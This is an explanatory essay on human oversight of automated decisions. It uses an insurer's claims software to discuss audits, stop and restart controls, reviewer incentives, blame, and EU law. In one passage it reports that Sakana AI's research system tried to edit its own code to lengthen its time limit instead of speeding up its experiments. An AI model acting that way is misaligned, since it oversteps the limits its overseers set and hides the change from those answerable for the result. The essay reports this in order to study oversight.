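People can detect some shared errors without knowing the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues asked models about pairs of opposite statements, such as "61 is less than 72" and, separately, "61 is more than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. The insurer could likewise ask whether a policy covers the damage and, separately, whether the policy excludes it. A model that is consistently wrong will pass this test, so people still need to audit a random sample of claims on which the software and the AI reviewer agree. Kim and colleagues similarly recommend checking each pairing of models against known correct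 answers.

### From one wrong claim to a new rule

Suppose an auditor finds that the insurer's software subtracted the excess twice because hail had damaged two cars on the same policy. The auditor corrects the payment and records which rule caused the error. Somebody then searches the records for every claim with two cars on one policy, and finds ten for each working day. Sampling took weeks to find the first error, but a search for a known cause can find the rest in minutes. If the rule has been in force for 200 working days, the insurer owes money to about 2,000 customers.

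The rule's owner decides whether to change it. An error that occurs twice a year may not justify a new rule, and the insurer could flag such claims for a person to review instead. This error does justify a change, so the owner runs the old and new versions on the past year's claims and reads a sample of each kind of decision that differs, to check whether the correction has caused other errors. After the change, auditors read two-car claims again. If 299 in a row are correct, they can be 95% confident that the error now affects fewer than 1% of them. At ten claims a day, this takes 30 working days.

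An organisation can make this process compulsory. USDA requires a state to produce a corrective action plan if its error rate reaches 6%, or if it reviews less than 98% of its required sample. The second condition discourages states from leaving out awkward cases. Errors must also reach someone who can fix their cause. According to Oklahoma Adult and Family Services' *Quality control*, the state's reviewers refer every error to programme staff, who notify the local offices. Those offices can correct a clerk's mistake, but they can't correct a faulty national rule.

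Until the new rule is ready, the insurer can hold two-car claims for a person to decide, which takes less than an hour a day. Any auditor or reviewer should be able to order this hold without asking permission, since a mistaken one delays only ten claims. Stopping all 10,000 claims is far more disruptive, so the insurer might reserve that power for a duty manager who is available whenever the software is running, and write down in advance which findings require a stop.

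Restarting an automated system should be harder than stopping it. Riz à Porta and colleagues describe how, at many European airports, a screener who notices too few planted images must retrain and pass a test before returning to screening. The insurer could apply the same principle to its software. Before a corrected rule goes back into use, its owner would have to show that it handles the cases that failed, and someone outside the owner's department would have to agree.

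Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, warn against treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control. The insurer can test how well its own control works with an unannounced drill. If the software makes 1,000 decisions an hour and the duty manager takes 30 minutes to stop it, it will make another 500 decisions in that time.

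## Authority, incentives and blame in oversight jobs

Whether people use the controls they have depends on how much authority comes with the job, what the employer rewards and who takes the blame. A duty manager who can stop the insurer's software within minutes may still hesitate, because stopping it holds up thousands of customers and the manager will have to explain a false alarm, but not an ordinary day when the software kept running.

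### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, treat oversight as effective when it reduces risk. They argue that an overseer needs four things:

- *Causal power* is the ability to change what the system does or what follows from it. A broken stop button doesn't provide it.
- *Epistemic access* is enough knowledge to recognise a risk and to know which action would reduce it.
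- *Self-control* is the ability to choose an action and carry it out. An exhausted person may lack it, and so may someone whose job is too dull for anyone to concentrate on.
- *Fitting intentions* means wanting to reduce the risk, while giving proper weight to other people's interests.

The conditions apply to people who set rules as well as to people who judge cases:

| Condition | Claims reviewer | Rule-setter |
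|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Can overturn a decision before it takes effect | Can change or suspend a rule, even one that saves the insurer money |
| Epistemic access | Sees the photographs, bill and policy, and can phone the garage | Sees audits and appeals, and knows how the software applies the rule |
| Self-control | Has enough time for each claim, and regular breaks | Has working hours set aside for revising rules |
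| Fitting intentions | Gains nothing by approving quickly | Doesn't depend on a savings target that a fairer rule would miss |

Someone who meets three of the conditions may still achieve nothing. The Australian staff who objected to Robodebt knew about the false debts and wanted to prevent them, but had no power to do so. People who oversee rules can be in the same position. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), 2025) gives the example of Ofqual, a British exams regulator that used an algorithm to standardise grades in 2020. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group could not change how the regulator used the algorithm.

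Overseers can have the wrong intentions without being malicious. Sterz and colleagues describe a personnel manager who must invite the best candidates to interview and also correct unfairness in the software that ranks them. These duties conflict if the manager can correct the unfairness only by inviting people who look less suitable. The insurer would create the same conflict if it asked the manager responsible for cutting repair costs to define "beyond repair". A badly designed job can also lead people to overturn correct decisions just to feel needed.

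Overseers also need to know what their job is. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which 12 people with expertise in psychology or computer science had 20 minutes to oversee an AI system that had graded 82 exam answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. They preferred to look for the AI's typical mistakes or concentrate on borderline grades. They also wanted their responsibilities defined more clearly. The workshops collected participants' views but did not measure how many errors each approach caught.

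The four conditions come from a philosophical argument, not an experiment, and Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much power or knowledge is enough. The insurer can use the conditions to find out why a reviewer is failing, but it needs planted claims and audits to detect the failure.

### Blame without control

According to Sterz and colleagues, causal power, epistemic access and self-control also make a person morally responsible for an outcome. A reviewer who lacks any one of them isn't responsible in this sense, but may be blamed anyway. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) examined several well-known accidents involving automated systems, and their press coverage, to show how someone with little control over the system can wrongly be held responsible. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead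 protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human operator, according to EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers.

Suppose the insurer tells each reviewer to clear 300 flagged claims in an eight-hour day, which leaves 96 seconds for each. A reviewer approves the software's refusal of a genuine injury claim, and a newspaper reports it without mentioning the managers who set the target. The insurer can truthfully reply that a trained employee made the final decision. The reviewer had the formal power to overturn the refusal but not enough time to find out that it was wrong.

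Data & Society see the same danger for people who use AI agents. Users hand over judgement about how to do a task as well as the work itself, but remain formally accountable for the result. When the company Sakana AI tested a system for automating research, some experiments ran over their time limit, and the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. A scientist who saw only the finished result would not know this, but would have to answer for it. Data & Society therefore recommend that organisations assign oversight only to people who receive the time, training, authority and expertise to intervene, and that they secure access to records of what an agent did.

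Making someone formally accountable doesn't make them feel responsible. In an experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), people who oversaw a drone without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to its crash, than people who had a meaningful choice. Those feelings were reasonable. An employer that wants overseers to feel responsible would do better to give them real choices than to remind them of their duties.

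Fear of blame can also make oversight worse. The EDPS points out that reviewers may not override a decision if they expect to get in trouble should the software prove right. Sterz and colleagues add that requiring a report after every override may discourage justified ones. At the insurer, an override puts the reviewer's name on a new decision, while an approval leaves the software's decision as it was, so a cautious employee has a reason to approve. The insurer could make the two choices equally demanding by asking reviewers to give reasons for a random sample of both approvals and overrides.

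Operators are sometimes to blame, however. A reviewer who has enough time, information and authority but approves a claim without opening the file is responsible for the result. Managers who knew that reviewers did this and let it continue would share the responsibility.

Rule-setters are usually further from the harm, which may appear months after they wrote the rule, in a decision that carries someone else's name. Naming an owner for each rule makes it harder to shift the blame to a clerk, but an owner who needs the sales department's permission to change the rule becomes another crumple zone, blamed for something they don't control. The American market access rule handles this better, because it requires a broker's chief executive to certify the controls. When Knight Capital failed after a technician's mistake, the SEC penalised the firm.

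### What an employer has to pay for care

Even a reviewer with full authority has little to gain from checking carefully if the software is nearly always right. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School call the resulting problem the *human-AI contracting paradox*. The pay needed to keep people checking carefully rises sharply as AI becomes more reliable, according to Knowledge at Wharton.

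A simplified version needs three quantities. Careful checking costs the reviewer *c* per case in extra effort, a share *p* of the cases are wrong, and care raises the chance of catching a wrong one by *d*. Each careful check therefore catches an additional error with probability *pd*. A reviewer who cares only about effort and money will take care if:

reward per error found ≥ *c* ÷ (*pd*)

Suppose the effort is worth €1 to the reviewer and care raises the chance of catching an error by 0.6:

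| Claims the reviewer sees | Share that are wrong | Minimum reward per error found |
|---|---|---|
| Random claims | 0.5% | €333 |
| Random claims, with a tenth of the errors | 0.05% | €3,333 |
| Flagged claims | 7.4% | €22 |
| Flagged claims, with a tenth of the errors | 0.8% | €210 |

A good flag makes care much cheaper to reward, but improvements in the software still push the price up.

The total bill need not rise, though, because reviewers find fewer errors. Someone who reads 96 random claims a day would earn an average of about €96 a day in rewards at either error rate. They would receive €333 every three or four days at the higher rate, and €3,333 about every seven weeks at the lower one. Few people would want to be paid this way. Reviewers would also be tempted to call correct decisions wrong, so the insurer would have to verify each override and deduct money for unjustified ones.

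The bill rises if the employer pays for correct results instead of for errors found. A reviewer who approves every random claim unread is right 99.5% of the time, and one who catches 60% of the errors is right 99.8% of the time. To make that improvement worth €1 of effort per claim, the insurer would have to pay €333 for every correct decision, or about €32,000 a day for each reviewer. Nearly all of this money would reward reviewers for the software's accuracy.

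*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves that this problem extends beyond simple bonuses. If pay depends only on whether the finished work is correct, the cost of even the best scheme grows without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero. The proof assumes that the employer can't observe effort or fine the worker, and it leaves out professional pride and the fear of losing one's job. Knowledge at Wharton argues that professional norms alone are not enough to sustain attention when AI rarely fails, but some professionals do keep looking, such as the radiologists who found hundreds of blood clots that an AI had missed.

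According to Knowledge at Wharton, employers might delay adopting the AI, rely on it entirely and accept some failures, or choose a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. A better option is an AI with predictable weaknesses, so that people can check only the cases where it tends to fail. In the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon also recommends making inspection faster or easier. If the insurer halved the effort by showing the repair bill next to the photographs, the necessary reward would halve too.

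Yin and colleagues propose instead that the employer plant wrong AI answers in a known share of cases and pay the reviewer a bonus for each one corrected. If the insurer added 85 planted claims to its 538 flagged ones, a bonus of about €12 per planted error would be enough, however good the software became. The bonuses would cost about €620 a day, plus the time spent reading the planted claims.

The scheme works only if reviewers can't tell which errors are planted, and about a third of the planted images in one airport study looked unrealistic. Yin and colleagues suggest planting real mistakes the AI has made. In their tests, the scheme cut the budget needed for accurate survey and protein research by 70% to 80%, but they assumed that workers would respond to bonuses as the theory predicts.

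In *When Thinking Pays Off*, Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025) tested bonuses on 180 people, who had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images. For each image, they could accept an AI's answer or solve it themselves. One group earned 6p for every correct answer. The other two earned 3p, plus a bonus for correct answers they had worked out themselves. One of these two groups could earn a 3p bonus on every image, while the other could earn a 6p bonus only on images where the AI's confidence was low.

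| | No bonus | Bonus on every image | Bonus where the AI was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Chose to solve it, then gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
| Correct overall | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Correct on images where people usually beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |

The bonuses changed people's behaviour far more than their accuracy. Some people who chose to solve an image and then gave the AI's answer had reached the same conclusion themselves, but others wrote that they had done it for the money. The targeted bonus looks more promising, since the gain came mostly where people had something to add. But the overall differences in accuracy are tiny compared with the differences between individuals. Holstein and colleagues report them as statistically significant, but with 60 people in each group they could easily be due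 to chance.

Deciding how to pay rule-setters is harder, because the only sign that a rule is good may be losses that never happen. A bonus for cutting the number of claims people review would reward rule-setters for removing useful flags. The insurer should base any bonus on the error rate that independent auditors find, including errors that cost only the customer money.

### Whether to require human review

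If reviewers often lack the time, power or motivation to correct a machine, a law that requires human review may do more harm than good. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that most of the evidence shows people cannot provide the protection these policies rely on. The requirement then makes a flawed system look safe. An agency can buy software that it could not otherwise defend, and when the software harms someone, the agency and the vendor can blame the person who signed the decision.

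Green would require an agency, before using an algorithm, to show that it suits the decision and to produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public could then review and reject the plan. Before telling customers that people check its decisions, the insurer could apply the same standard by measuring how many planted errors its reviewers catch.

Later research gives more reason to test human review than to reject it. Most bail judges' overrides made decisions worse, while many radiologists' overrides improved them, so an organisation can't know which result to expect without a test. Approval beforehand can fail too, because it depends on honest information. An Australian Cabinet committee approved Robodebt based on a proposal that didn't mention income averaging. An approval can also go out of date when the software or the cases change, so it should expire.

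Mitchell and colleagues start from the opposite premise, that AI agents make human supervision unavoidable. Nobody can list in advance everything an agent might do, and most organisations cannot afford to test long tasks thoroughly, so somebody has to judge an agent's actions while it works. The overseer's attention, memory and skill are therefore parts of the safety system, and a company that neglects them has an incomplete system. Mitchell and colleagues argue that developers currently measure speed and accuracy and leave oversight to users, who must approve actions and watch for danger while pursuing their own goals.

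Under one proposal, developers would add pauses at important moments and displays that help users regain their understanding of what an agent is doing. Employers would train people to recognise fatigue, rotate them and protect their skills, which using the AI can erode. AI companies also train models on people's reactions, so careless approvals could teach a future model that a bad action was acceptable.

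Mitchell and colleagues make the best argument for spending money on the overseer's working conditions, and some of their remedies, such as breaks, have good evidence behind them. But they did not test the remedies together, and better displays can't make 424 hours of reading fit into a working week. Their proposals suit an organisation that has already chosen a small number of decisions for people to supervise. They also can't replace authority, because even an alert and well-informed overseer needs the power to intervene.

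**The right to be heard.** Some people would require individual review even if it made decisions no more accurate. On this view, an institution that is about to harm someone owes that person a chance to answer and a reply from somebody who can understand the answer and change the decision, even if the decision is correct. Courts have long recognised such a duty in public administration. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), for example, the US Supreme Court ruled that the state must offer welfare recipients a hearing before it stops their payments.

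Most human review does not meet this standard. A reviewer who only reads a flagged claim never hears from the customer, and the bail judges usually asked defendants no questions. Hearings can also take much less staff time than having a person approve every claim, because only people who receive an unfavourable decision need one. If the insurer refuses or reduces 500 claims a day and one in ten of those customers asks to speak to somebody, the 50 half-hour conversations would occupy just over three employees, compared with the 104 needed to review every claim.

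Accuracy still matters, because a hearing officer who gives in to the most persistent customers is unfair to the quieter ones. The insurer could reduce this risk by letting the officer correct any factual error and grant exceptions for recorded reasons, and then auditing those reasons. If the facts are right but the rule is unfair, the officer should also report the rule to its owner, since other customers will have the same problem and most of them won't ask for a hearing.

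### What EU law requires

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, generally forbids decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises them, or the person has explicitly consented. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The rules are stricter for health data, so the insurer would normally need a customer's explicit consent before software alone could decide an injury claim from medical records.

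An organisation can't avoid Article 22 just by having a clerk sign the result. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated scores that predicted whether people would repay their debts, and sold them to lenders. After a lender refused her a loan, a woman challenged SCHUFA, which argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant a contract. The Court did not say how often a lender must depart from the scores to avoid drawing strongly on them. The EDPS advises organisations to presume that a decision is automated wherever staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, though it offers this as practical guidance, not legal interpretation.

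Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, override it and stop the system. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

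| Form of oversight | GDPR Article 22 | AI Act Article 14, for high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|
| Case-by-case approval | Doesn't apply if a person really decides, but may apply if they merely follow the software | Reviewers must be able to understand and override each result |
| Oversight by exception | Applies to unflagged decisions with serious effects | Allowed in general, if people can monitor the system and step in |
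| Oversight by design | Applies to all decisions with serious effects, however good the rules are | Built-in limits count as a measure, but people must also be able to oversee the system in use |

Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve every decision. One exception is for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Of Sterz's four conditions, the Act covers power and knowledge fairly well but has little on whether overseers have a reason to make the effort. Mitchell and colleagues likewise complain that such rules list what overseers must be able to do but don't address whether they realistically can.

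No organisation has to comply with Article 14 yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law known as the AI Omnibus came into force six days earlier and postponed it. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the main duties for stand-alone high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027. Those for high-risk AI built into products start on 2 August 2028 (Leaseurope, 2026).

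Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, found that by early 2026 the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents, and the technical standard on human oversight was still a draft. They classify customer-service agents that take part in insurance decisions as high-risk. But the AI Act's list of high-risk uses covers only risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, so Article 14 probably won't apply to software that decides motor claims. A driver whose claim is refused by the insurer's software would have to rely on Article 22 of the GDPR, which already applies.
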